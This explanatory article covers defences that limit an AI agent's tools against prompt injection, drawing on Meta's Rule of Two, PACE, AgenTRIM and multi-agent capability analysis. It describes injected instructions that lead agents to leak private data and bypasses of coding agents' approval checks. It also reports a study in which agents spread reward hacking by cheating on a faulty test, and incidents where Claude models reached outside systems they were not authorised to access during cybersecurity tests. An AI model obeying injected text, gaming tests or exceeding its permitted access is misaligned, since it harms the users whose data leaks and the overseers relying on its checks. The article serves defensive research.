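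Splitting a tool never raises the smallest possible loss, because the company could still withhold both halves. But if one customer in ten writes from an address that isn't on the list, the agent can't answer them, and the company loses roughly another 4 of T1's 40 points.

Combining the two ideas means no task on the list has to be dropped. T4 gets M and P in a session without private data, so P does not have to be removed, and T1 gets M, C and the restricted version of S.

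| Policy | Tasks lost | Usefulness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove F and C permanently | T1, T3 | 55 |
| Grant each task only its own tools | T1 | 40 |
| Limit S to approved recipients and remove P | T4 | 10 |
| Grant tools per task and limit S to approved recipients | None | 0 |

The zero is too optimistic, because an approved recipient could be the attacker. A customer on the list could email a request for other customers' records, and the agent could use C to look them up and then mail them back. The company can prevent this by narrowing C as well. The host program would read the sender's address, let the agent open only that customer's record, and send the reply only to the address on file. An attacker who forged a customer's address would then gain nothing, because the reply would go to the real customer, but one who had broken into the customer's mailbox would still get that one record.

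The figures also hold only if nothing dangerous passes between sessions. If T2 saves its web digest among the private files and T3 later opens it, hidden instructions from a web page would reach a session that holds customer records and can send mail. To prevent this, the host program must mark the digest as untrusted and treat F as a source of untrusted content whenever the agent opens a marked file.

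### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, applies the trifecta to single sessions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

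A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model's input contains nothing from the old one. Meta credits Willison's trifecta and a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Property [C] is broader than Willison's "way out" because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

Under this rule T1 has all three properties, but the company doesn't have to give it up, because Meta allows such a task if a person approves the agent's actions or another reliable check validates them. If checking the replies takes a quarter of the time the agent saves, T1 loses 10 points instead of 40. The rule is stricter about T5 than the office example is. Sorting the inbox changes state, and a real mailbox holds private data, so T5 would need supervision too.

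Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders [BC], running it in a test environment without real data [AC], or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft [AB]. The last option, which is the restricted version of S, shows that Meta doesn't require developers to remove a tool in order to remove a property, as long as the tool's remaining uses can't complete the attack.

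Similar limits apply to a public travel assistant. It searches the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. It may also open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. Otherwise, an attacker could get it to request an address containing the user's details.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts as [AC], browsing the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The web text stays in the model's input, but instructions hidden in it can no longer make the agent send data out. This would suit a task that compares suppliers' prices with an internal budget and leaves the result for a colleague. It doesn't help with T1, which has to send something at the end.

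Meta says the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer, and warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An agent that satisfies the rule may still hold twenty tools it doesn't need. The rule also applies to each agent separately, so a team of agents can break it even when every member complies, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) points out.

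### Choosing the tools before the task begins

The office agent's tasks come with a list of the tools they need. Real requests are written in sentences without such a list, so a system has to choose the tools for each one. It should choose them before the agent reads any outside text, or an attacker could influence the choice. AgentDojo, the public test set used to evaluate PRISM, includes a simple defence of this kind called the tool filter, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools for the whole task.

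The results depend heavily on how predictable the task is. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that the filter reduced GPT-4o's success on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks by about eight percentage points. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark, in which an agent has to adapt to what it finds along the way. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same filter on that benchmark with three newer models, which completed between 63% and 75% of the tasks without the filter and between 8% and 9% with it.

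Other defences also did worse on the harder benchmark. *AgentDyn* compared five of them, and the best completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's. The 40-point loss from granting tools per task is therefore a best case, which assumes that someone can name the needed tools in advance.

A fixed plan also gives little protection if the host program doesn't enforce it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided what to do at each step, and 79.05% of the time when it first wrote a plan. The plan helped most of the models notice that an injected instruction didn't belong, but they could still call every tool.

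When it isn't clear which task a request belongs to, a system can grant fewer tools. PRISM does this when the model that assigns requests to roles has low confidence. It grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and asks the user to confirm any others. If a request to the office agent could be either T1 or T3, this rule would give the agent C and S and require confirmation for M or F. Granting the tools for both tasks would complete the trifecta.

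Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a further safeguard. A classifier chooses permissions for each task, but it can't exceed a fixed limit for the agent's role or grant a combination that company policy forbids. A classifier error could then make the agent less useful without granting a forbidden combination. So far Noyan has published 600 synthetic office requests, each labelled with the permissions it needs, and says this work doesn't prove that the design performs well.

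Surapani and colleagues also warn that the request itself may be ambiguous or manipulated. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request could unknowingly ask for broader permissions than the job needs.

### Granting tools one step at a time

A host program that chooses tools again before every step can adapt as the task unfolds, but it can miss the trifecta entirely if it checks only the tools available at that moment. In T1, the agent could hold only M while it reads the message, only C while it looks up the customer, and only S while it replies. By the last step, the model's input would still contain both the stranger's text and the private record, and the agent could send mail. The host program therefore has to track what has already entered the session.

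Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a step-by-step method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Every tool has a contract with these entries:

- the facts that must hold before the agent can use it
- the facts that become true afterwards
- its cost, which is 1 in their tests
- its risk level, which is low, medium or high
- the authorisation facts that must hold before the agent may see it, such as "recipient confirmed"

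These contracts resemble the rules of an attack graph, except that they describe honest work. Each call adds facts, and nothing removes them. The method searches for a path from the current facts to the user's goal, and picks the path $\pi$ with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in \pi} \text{risk}(t)$$

A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses the penalty $\lambda$. Suppose one route to the goal has $L_{\text{risk}}$ steps, one of which uses a high-risk tool, and another has $L_{\text{safe}}$ steps and no risk. Their scores are $L_{\text{risk}} + 4\lambda$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$, so they tie when

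$$\lambda^{\dagger} = \frac{L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{risk}}}{4}.$$

The method takes the safe route when $\lambda$ is above this threshold. If the safe route is five steps longer, the threshold is 1.25. At the default setting, $\lambda = 2$, the method takes the safe route if it is at most seven steps longer.

The authorisation gate then filters the tools the model sees. It starts with the tools on the chosen path that could run now and hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts are missing. If that leaves nothing, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm a recipient. If no trusted tool can do so, it shows no risky tool and asks for help. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending mail, while an agent asked to reply sees it only after the recipient is confirmed.

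Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with about 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authority to use it. They ran three differently worded attacks on each of these 80, for a total of 240 adversarial trials. The agent in the main test was a simple program that follows an injected instruction whenever the required tool is visible to it.

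| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest path | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda = 2$ | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

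They then repeated the last comparison with seven real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, running all 240 trials on each. Every model made the harmful call in 25% of trials when it saw the next tool on the shortest path, and in no trials with the gate. The gate added about 17% to the text the models processed, mostly because of the extra authorisation steps.

These results are weaker evidence than the zeros suggest. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels, gates and attacks themselves. The 25% is the 20 of 80 tasks whose shortest path used a dangerous tool. All seven models scored the same, possibly because the test setup forced them to choose a visible tool wherever the service allowed it. If so, the test measured which tools were visible and revealed little about the models.

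The tasks were also too easy to measure lost usefulness. The agent completed every one with all the tools visible, and the contracts described each step it would need. It remains unknown how often the gate would hide a tool that an unforeseen task required, and this benchmark can't measure it.

The penalty $\lambda$ also did not trade safety against usefulness, although Iyer and Suresh Babu intended it to. Attacks failed at every setting because the gate stops them whatever path the method picks. A low penalty only led the method to pick shortcuts that the gate then blocked, which is why 20 of the 182 tasks failed at $\lambda = 0.5$. An operator would have no reason to choose a low value on these tasks.

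The gate's protection depends entirely on the authorisation facts. When the attacks could write a false authorisation into the agent's state, their success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the gate. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore allow only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a check of verified data, to set these facts.

Even genuine authorisation wouldn't protect T1. In Iyer and Suresh Babu's set of tools, reading an email can confirm the reply's recipient from the message's verified details. The office agent's job is to reply to whoever writes, so a thief would unlock S just by sending it a message. Iyer and Suresh Babu state that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, and they acknowledge that separate risk levels can't represent tools that are dangerous only in combination. The method rates F and C as low risk because they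 only read data, so it never gates them.

### Step-by-step filtering on an independent benchmark

Betser and colleagues tested their own system, AgenTRIM, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that others wrote. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, set in an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack.

AgenTRIM first takes an inventory of the agent's tools by reading its code and running each tool. It labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk. While the agent works, it filters each step according to the calls the agent proposes:

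- If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, every low-risk tool is available.
- If it proposes only high-risk calls, just those tools are available.
- If it proposes both kinds, only the low-risk tools are available and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A second language model then evaluates every high-risk call. It is given a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning, so an agent misled by an attacker can't pass the attacker's claims on to it.

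The filter alone would let an injected payment through. If the agent proposes only the payment, the payment tool becomes available, and the judge has to stop the call. AgenTRIM is therefore closer to checking calls than to withholding tools, and it makes attacks less likely to succeed without guaranteeing to stop them. The judge's summary also draws on the results of earlier calls, so an attacker's text might still influence it.

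| Defence, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| Tool filter for the whole task | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

AgenTRIM stopped more attacks than the tool filter, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. The gain in usefulness probably doesn't come from hiding tools. Just repeating the user's request raised task success slightly more than AgenTRIM did, and AgenTRIM's progress summaries also remind the agent what it was doing. When Betser and colleagues removed the summaries, task success dropped significantly. A current model may need such reminders less than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

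AgenTRIM's results depend heavily on its risk labels. In the Slack tasks, 12.7% of attacks still succeeded, mainly because of one that asked the agent to visit a certain website, which worked about half of the time. AgenTRIM had labelled the tool that fetches web pages as low risk, even though web requests can also send data out. Labelling every tool as high risk reduced successful attacks but substantially lowered task success, while labelling every tool as low risk let many more attacks through.

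Granting tools at each step also made tasks take about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much as with the unprotected agent. Permanent removal adds no running costs, so if the agent needs a tool only once a year, it may be cheaper to remove the tool and have a person do the job.

### Computing a minimum cut before every call

PACE, Li and colleagues' system, applies a minimum cut to an agent while it works. The host program pauses each tool call before running it and draws a graph of where the call's contents came from. The sources are private data and anything an outsider may have written. The sink is the harmful effect that the call could have, such as mail leaving the company. The waiting call's edges have finite capacity, but edges from earlier calls have infinite capacity because nobody can undo those calls.

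This leaves very little to optimise. Every path to the sink has to enter the waiting call through one of its arguments and leave through its effect. The host program can block the call, or it can remove every argument that private or untrusted material has reached. If $A^{*}$ is the set of those arguments, the price of the minimum cut is

$$\min\Big\{\kappa(\text{block the call}),\ \sum_{a \in A^{*}} \kappa(a)\Big\}.$$

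Suppose the office agent is about to send a reply whose recipient came from a stranger's message and whose text came from the customer database. If blocking the call carries a penalty of 5 and removing each argument carries a penalty of 3, the minimum cut blocks the call, because removing both arguments would total 6. Li and colleagues prove that the choice always comes down to this comparison under PACE's rules, so a single pass through the graph finds the answer. They keep the general minimum-cut formulation in case later versions have more complicated graphs.

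In practice, operators rarely have a choice. Removing an argument is a valid cut only if the operator can guarantee that the agent would have made the same call whatever the argument's value, and nobody can usually guarantee this for a language model. The minimum cut is then to block every potentially harmful call that private or untrusted material has reached, and most useful office work involves such calls.

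PACE's other check is closer to granting tools per task. It turns the user's request into a temporary permission that limits the purpose, data, arguments, amount and time. It bases this permission only on the user's own words, so nothing the agent finds later can widen it. Before a tool call runs, the host program works out what the call would do and compares each effect with the permission.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. Two of the eight benchmarks show the difference most clearly.

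| Version | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Minimum cut alone | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check alone | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The effect check provided most of the security with far less loss of usefulness. The complete system stays useful because the effect check can restore a call the cut has blocked. On AgentDyn, there was something for the cut to sever in 88% of recorded calls (5,842 of 6,647), but it never removed an argument and let the rest of the call proceed. Li and colleagues report that the full combination added no security benefit over a simpler version.

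Li and colleagues compared the complete PACE system with other defences on eight full benchmarks and three models. In 79 comparisons, each covering one type of attack on one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14, and was beaten in three by defences that completed far fewer tasks. PACE lost at most 2.92 percentage points of usefulness compared with an unprotected agent. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack on gpt-5.6-luna from 100% to 8.1%.

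The loss of usefulness may be larger on other work. On the 60 AgentDyn cases in the separate test of the parts, task success fell by half, from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues note that these cases have a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark. A company whose work resembles the 60 cases could lose far more than three points. It would also have to prepare permission rules for its own tools, as Li and colleagues did beforehand for each benchmark.

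The formal guarantee doesn't apply to these results either. Li and colleagues prove that no recorded path from private data to a harmful effect can succeed if the host program carries out the cut and checks the final version of the call. They call the system that meets these conditions the certified version, but they tested one that can undo the cut by restoring a blocked call and can repair a call without checking it again. They didn't report the certified version's usefulness. Since it can't restore blocked calls, it would probably complete about as few tasks as the cut alone.

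Li and colleagues also found that in 375 of AgentDojo's 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, the attack required an action outside the permission derived from the user's request. In the other 254, about 40%, the attack needed only actions that the permission covered. This was true of 84 of the 144 banking pairings, because many users had asked the agent to make a payment and the attacker wanted a payment too.

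Few of the benchmark's standard attacks got past PACE, even when they aimed at actions the user had permitted. Li and colleagues also simulated a persistent attacker by having a model rewrite an attack up to 50 times. The rewritten attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 goals against the unprotected agent and on none against PACE. But all 30 goals lay outside the user's permission, so the test doesn't show how PACE would fare against a persistent attacker who wants something the user has already allowed. Withholding unneeded tools can't stop that attacker, so the operator would have to narrow the permitted action itself, for example by fixing the payee and the amount before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote.

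## What changes when several agents work together?

The removals so far have concerned a single agent. Suppose the company divides its office agent in two. A reader holds M and C, so it can read mail and look up customers, and a sender holds only S. The closure algorithm finds each agent safe, because the reader cannot send data out and the sender has no private data. But if the reader can pass text to the sender, the two agents together still hold the dangerous combination M, C and S. A stranger's email can then make the reader look up the customer list and pass it to the sender to mail out.

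### Why approving agents one by one fails

Spera reduces the problem to three capabilities and one rule:

$$u_1 \land u_2 \rightarrow f$$

An agent that holds only $u_1$ can't reach the forbidden outcome $f$, nor can one that holds only $u_2$, but the two can reach it together. This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition, because one member alone could then reach anything the team could. With joint preconditions, a reviewer can assess each agent correctly and still approve an unsafe team, because each review covers only half of the combination. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades, and deliberately keeps the example small.

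The remedy is to check the agents' pooled capabilities. Spera proves that a team of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pool contains a dangerous combination. One run of the closure algorithm on the pool detects this, so an operator doesn't need to list all the dangerous combinations in advance, as Spera proposes. If ten agents are safe together, every smaller team drawn from them is safe too, so the operator doesn't have to test all 1,013 possible teams of two or more.

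Pooling can be too cautious because it assumes that agents can use each other's tools as freely as their own. If the reader could pass the sender only an order number, the customer list would not leak, even though the pool contains M, C and S.

The risk also depends on how common joint preconditions are. Spera's figure of 42.6% combines 500 recorded runs from ToolBench, of which 47.4% contained a joint dependency, and 400 from TaskBench, of which 36.5% did. A program marked a step as joint if the run contained all its preconditions and none of them alone would have been enough. Two people also labelled a tenth of the runs by hand, and their agreement on the ToolBench runs was substantial (0.81, where 1 is perfect). TaskBench supplies its own labels of which tools depend on which. Spera plans to repeat the test on two more collections. The figure counts dependencies between tools, not how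 often a company would give the two halves of a dangerous combination to different agents.

### Testing Spera's other theorems

Spera builds several further results on the same framework, and two of them fail on the three-capability example itself. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that each addition unlocks less as the agent gains more. Let $g(B)$ be the number of capabilities, including forbidden ones, that a set $B$ brings within reach of an agent that starts with none. In the example,

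$$g(\{u_1\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_2\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_1, u_2\}) = 3.$$

The pair adds 3, because the second capability also unlocks $f$. With diminishing returns, the pair could add at most 2. This example therefore refutes a claim that Spera's proof relies on, that the size of a closure always has diminishing returns.

Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the capability that unlocks the most, achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible gain. Without diminishing returns, the search can do far worse. Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock 100 other capabilities but neither unlocks anything alone, while $w_1$ and $w_2$ each unlock one. If the agent may gain two capabilities, the greedy search picks $w_1$ and $w_2$ and ends with four capabilities, while picking $u_1$ and $u_2$ would give 102. A security reviewer who judged each new tool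 by what it unlocks alone would make the same mistake and rate $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the least powerful.

In the paper's abstract, Spera also claims the 63% guarantee for a greedy defence against an attacker who adds rules, but later lists such defences as an open problem. The greedy guarantee for hitting sets still holds, because it depends on how many dangerous combinations each removal blocks, and that number shrinks as earlier removals block more of them.

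The other result that fails on the example concerns an audit meant to cover every capability an agent could safely gain. Spera's proof assumes that any safe addition supplies the last missing precondition of some rule. An agent with no capabilities can safely gain $u_1$, but the rule still lacks $u_2$, so the proof fails. The audit may therefore leave out safe additions, which would make the agent less useful but not less safe.

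Spera claims, mistakenly, that recognising a dangerous combination is coNP-complete. This mistake is harder to explain, because the paper's own proof lists the few closure runs that settle the question. The hardness argument starts from the problem of recognising a minimal hitting set, which is also easy because a few checks settle it. Spera repeats the claim in the companion paper on Datalog.

Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there may be a commercial interest in their adoption. None of these errors affects the central result about teams, which anyone can check by hand.

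### Adding up what an agent can influence

Pooling does not account for which agents can influence which others. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, such as a shared queue. Two agents that can message each other are linked in both directions, because a reply or returned file can carry instructions back to the sender.

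An arrow stays in the graph only if the two agents' actions are far enough apart in the company's hierarchy. If the smallest unit that contains two resources lies $D$ levels below the top, their distance is

$$2^{-(2D+1)},$$

multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two files that belong to one small team are therefore close together, while a payment system and a software build system are far apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

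A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a chosen distance, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and none of these warnings applies:

| Warning | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | An agent can approve another's access and also influence that agent |
| Decision manipulation | An agent can influence whoever approves its access |
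| Cross-domain exposure | One agent can influence another, and their combined reach covers two areas that the company wants to keep apart |

In Parisel's worked example of an invented company, one agent requests the release of a resource and writes evidence to a review queue. Another agent reads the queue and decides whether to release the resource. The span of each agent's reach is at most 0.219, under the limit of 0.5, so a check of each agent's span would pass them both. The method still gives a decision-manipulation warning, because the requester can sway a decision about its own access.

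However, this warning depends on an unrelated permission. The threshold for an arrow is also 0.219, and the requester's arrow reaches it only because the approver can read a deployment policy in the engineering department. Without that permission, the distance falls to 0.055 and the arrow and warning disappear, even though the requester would still supply the evidence and the approver would still decide. A company could avoid this by setting the threshold to zero, but it would then have to authorise every link between agents.

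Parisel acknowledges that the distance ignores what an action does, so reading a file and deleting it count as equally close. The cross-domain warning also compares areas two at a time, so it can't represent a danger that requires three things at once, such as the trifecta. An operator could cover that case by running the closure algorithm on each connected group of agents.

### Counting who has to take part

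Another approach is to identify which participants must act together to cause an outcome. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts people as participants, such as a user who approves an agent's requests. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can cause the outcome but could not if any member dropped out. It is like a dangerous combination of tools, but made up of participants. If a bank's case handler can pay compensation directly, the handler is a coalition of one. If a reviewer must approve each payment, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer together. The bank can still pay its clients, but no participant can pay out money alone.

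Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They used a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's workspace.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Outcomes the main assistant can cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
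| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 69 |

OpenCode's plan mode stops the main assistant from using the ordinary file editor, but the assistant keeps the command line and can delegate work to other agents that also have it. It can therefore still change files, and all 537 outcomes remain possible without anyone else's approval. Gemini's plan mode removes the command line, which eliminates 86% of the outcomes that were possible by default.

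Blocking one route to an outcome does not stop a coalition whose members have another. An operator has to close every route to make the outcome impossible. If the aim is only to require a second participant, the operator has to close or add a check to every route that one participant can complete alone.

Approval checks have the same weakness. Codex inspects risky commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found ways around the inspection that let the assistant delete files inside the workspace without approval. Outside the workspace, the assistant still needed approval because a sandbox limited what any running program could touch. OpenCode had no such sandbox behind its check, and a similar gap there let the assistant act without approval. The team privately reported both problems in September.

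Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A Codex assistant can start other assistants with the same permissions, and each can cause the same outcomes alone. In Codex's automatic mode, a model reviews requests in place of the user, and that model can cause 134 of the outcomes by itself.

Requiring a second participant often reduces usefulness less than withholding a capability, because the action remains possible. Gemini's default mode keeps 552 outcomes possible but requires the user's confirmation for 473 of them, so the main loss is the user's time. The security gain depends on how carefully the user checks. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full participant, however readily that reviewer approves, and they measure which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

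### One shared gate or several separate cuts

A company with many agents can control them all at one point or cut the routes between them separately. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, compares these options for an attack in which a hidden instruction reaches many agents and later makes them cause damage. The instruction may arrive in shared software ($r$), enter a shared memory after release ($s$), or pass from agent to agent ($p$). In the first two cases, something must also activate it across many agents ($a$). Every route needs the agents to have authority for the damaging action ($g$). With the other shared conditions left out, the attack succeeds if

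$$g \land \big((r \land a) \lor (s \land a) \lor p\big).$$

Negating this formula gives three complete defences:

$$\neg g \ \lor\ (\neg a \land \neg p) \ \lor\ (\neg r \land \neg s \land \neg p)$$

The company can put one authorisation gate in front of every damaging action. Otherwise it must either block both activation and copying between agents, or secure the software, the shared memory and the links between agents. Scanning new software blocks only $r$, so it isn't a complete defence by itself.

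If $c$ is the usefulness lost through each measure, and the losses add up, the shared gate is the better choice when

$$c_g < c_p + \min(c_a,\ c_r + c_s).$$

Blocking messages between agents might reduce their usefulness less than a gate that delays every sensitive action if the company's agents hardly need to communicate, but it could reduce it more if they constantly exchange work.

A defence that needs two cuts fails if either one fails, so it is less reliable than a single gate that works as often as each cut. If every measure works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the gate holds 95% of the time, the pair of cuts about 90%, and the set of three about 86%. Combining complete defences adds safety. With both the gate and the pair in place, an attack gets through only if both defences fail, about 0.5% of the time. Matsuoka's example of a well-protected system cuts each route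 in at least two places.

The gate is a complete defence only if every damaging action has to pass through it. Matsuoka notes that a list of permissions in the agent's changeable instructions doesn't meet this condition. A rule that covers the file editor but not the command line doesn't meet it either.

Protected backups are another single measure that works against every route in Matsuoka's model. They can stop the first deletion from becoming a lasting loss across the company, though they don't prevent the deletion itself. If ordinary agents never need to alter the backups, withholding that access barely reduces their usefulness. Backups don't protect against data theft, because restoring a file doesn't remove the thief's copy.

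### When behaviour spreads between agents

These methods describe what agents can do, but not how one agent's conduct changes another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

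When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All the agents had the same basic tools for reading, writing, testing and submitting code, so a graph of their tools would have been the same in both cases.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the accepted label as permission, and that the teammate's code also shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails. Both probably contribute, since the label made a large difference but many agents copied rejected cheats too.

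Vaid also planted one cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate was 12% after the same three rounds. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted when the warning came.

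The effect varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, however, cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that started with an empty record. The tests covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

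An attack graph already assumes that every agent will do the worst it can, so the spread of cheating between agents doesn't make any new outcome reachable. The spread does matter when an operator lets an agent keep a risky tool because it behaved well in tests. The agent may have been tested alone, and one bad example in a shared record could make those results badly misleading. The spread also undermines any estimate that treats the agents' failures as independent.

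An operator could withhold the shared record, but then agents couldn't build on each other's work. Vaid suggests the narrower option of removing only the rejected cheats from the record, but hasn't tested it.

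## What if the model finds a route that is not in the graph?

Cheating can spread between agents without making any new outcome reachable, but only if the graph contains everything the agents can do. Every removal the closure algorithm approves depends on the same condition. The methods for choosing removals rely on four assumptions about how well the graph matches reality, and a language model can violate all of them.

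| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The graph contains every route | A general-purpose tool or an unnoticed connection opens another route | Confine the program that runs the tool and test its real connections |
| Every tool has the right labels | A tool has a second role that nobody recorded | Keep reviewed labels, and assume the wider role when in doubt |
| The attacker is separate from the worker | The agent does harm while pursuing its own task | Treat the agent itself as a possible attacker |
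| Removing a tool leaves other behaviour unchanged | The agent switches to a more powerful tool | Forbid the effect, whichever tool produces it |

Some network models, such as Dewri and colleagues', include an attacker who responds to the defence, but that attacker can only choose among routes already in the graph.

### Tools and connections that nobody recorded

Suppose the office agent also has X, the code-running tool with access to the private files and the internet. The staff use X only for spreadsheet calculations, so whoever draws the graph records it as a calculator with no part in the trifecta. The optimiser then withholds F and C, which loses 55 of the agent's 100 usefulness points, but a thief can still take the files through X alone. If the company withheld all six named tools, it would lose all 100 points and the files would still be exposed.

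The mistake is to describe X by its purpose instead of by what its process can reach. Coding agents have a similar weakness. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that work on a developer's computer. They found that access checks apply to individual tools and not to the whole process, so banning the file editor from writing to a file doesn't stop the agent from writing to it through the command line. They attribute this to the agents' designers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed on the assumption that any program may be hostile.

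Confining the process fixes this. If the operating system runs X under an account that can't open the private files, and a firewall blocks X's connections, the same limits apply to every program that X starts.

Even a careful analyst can't list every route. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, study harmful text that an agent saves and later rereads. They too describe the choice of cuts as a hitting-set problem, but add that the set of dangerous chains "may be infinite and not fully enumerable at design time". For example, an agent can copy text from one file to another any number of times, and each copy makes a longer chain.

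A graph can still handle an infinite number of chains, because a fixed set of tools has only a finite number of dangerous combinations. The problem is harder when the agent can create things that have no node in the graph, such as a new file, a script or a note to itself. Zha and Wang therefore sort content into a few classes and fix one cut for each, instead of solving the optimisation problem.

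| Kind of content | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|
| Files that define the agent's identity and rules | The agent cannot change them while it is running |
| Ordinary working files | The agent may write them, but cannot load one that outside text has influenced while it holds high-risk capabilities |
| Long-term memory | Only structured entries that pass fixed checks become trusted |
| Outside content that the agent must read | After reading it, the agent needs approval for high-risk actions or cannot take them |

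A new file now belongs to an existing class, so the graph is finite again. But for the office agent, the last rule would block every reply to a customer in T1 or send it to a person for approval, even when the customer's message was harmless. Zha and Wang report that the defence stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated and left ordinary work intact, but they give no task-completion rates that an operator could use to estimate the loss of usefulness.

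A graph can list all of an agent's tools correctly and still be wrong about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew this. The oldest incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. An attack graph drawn from the intended design would have had no edge from the test machine to the outside world, so the closure algorithm would have found every outside system unreachable.

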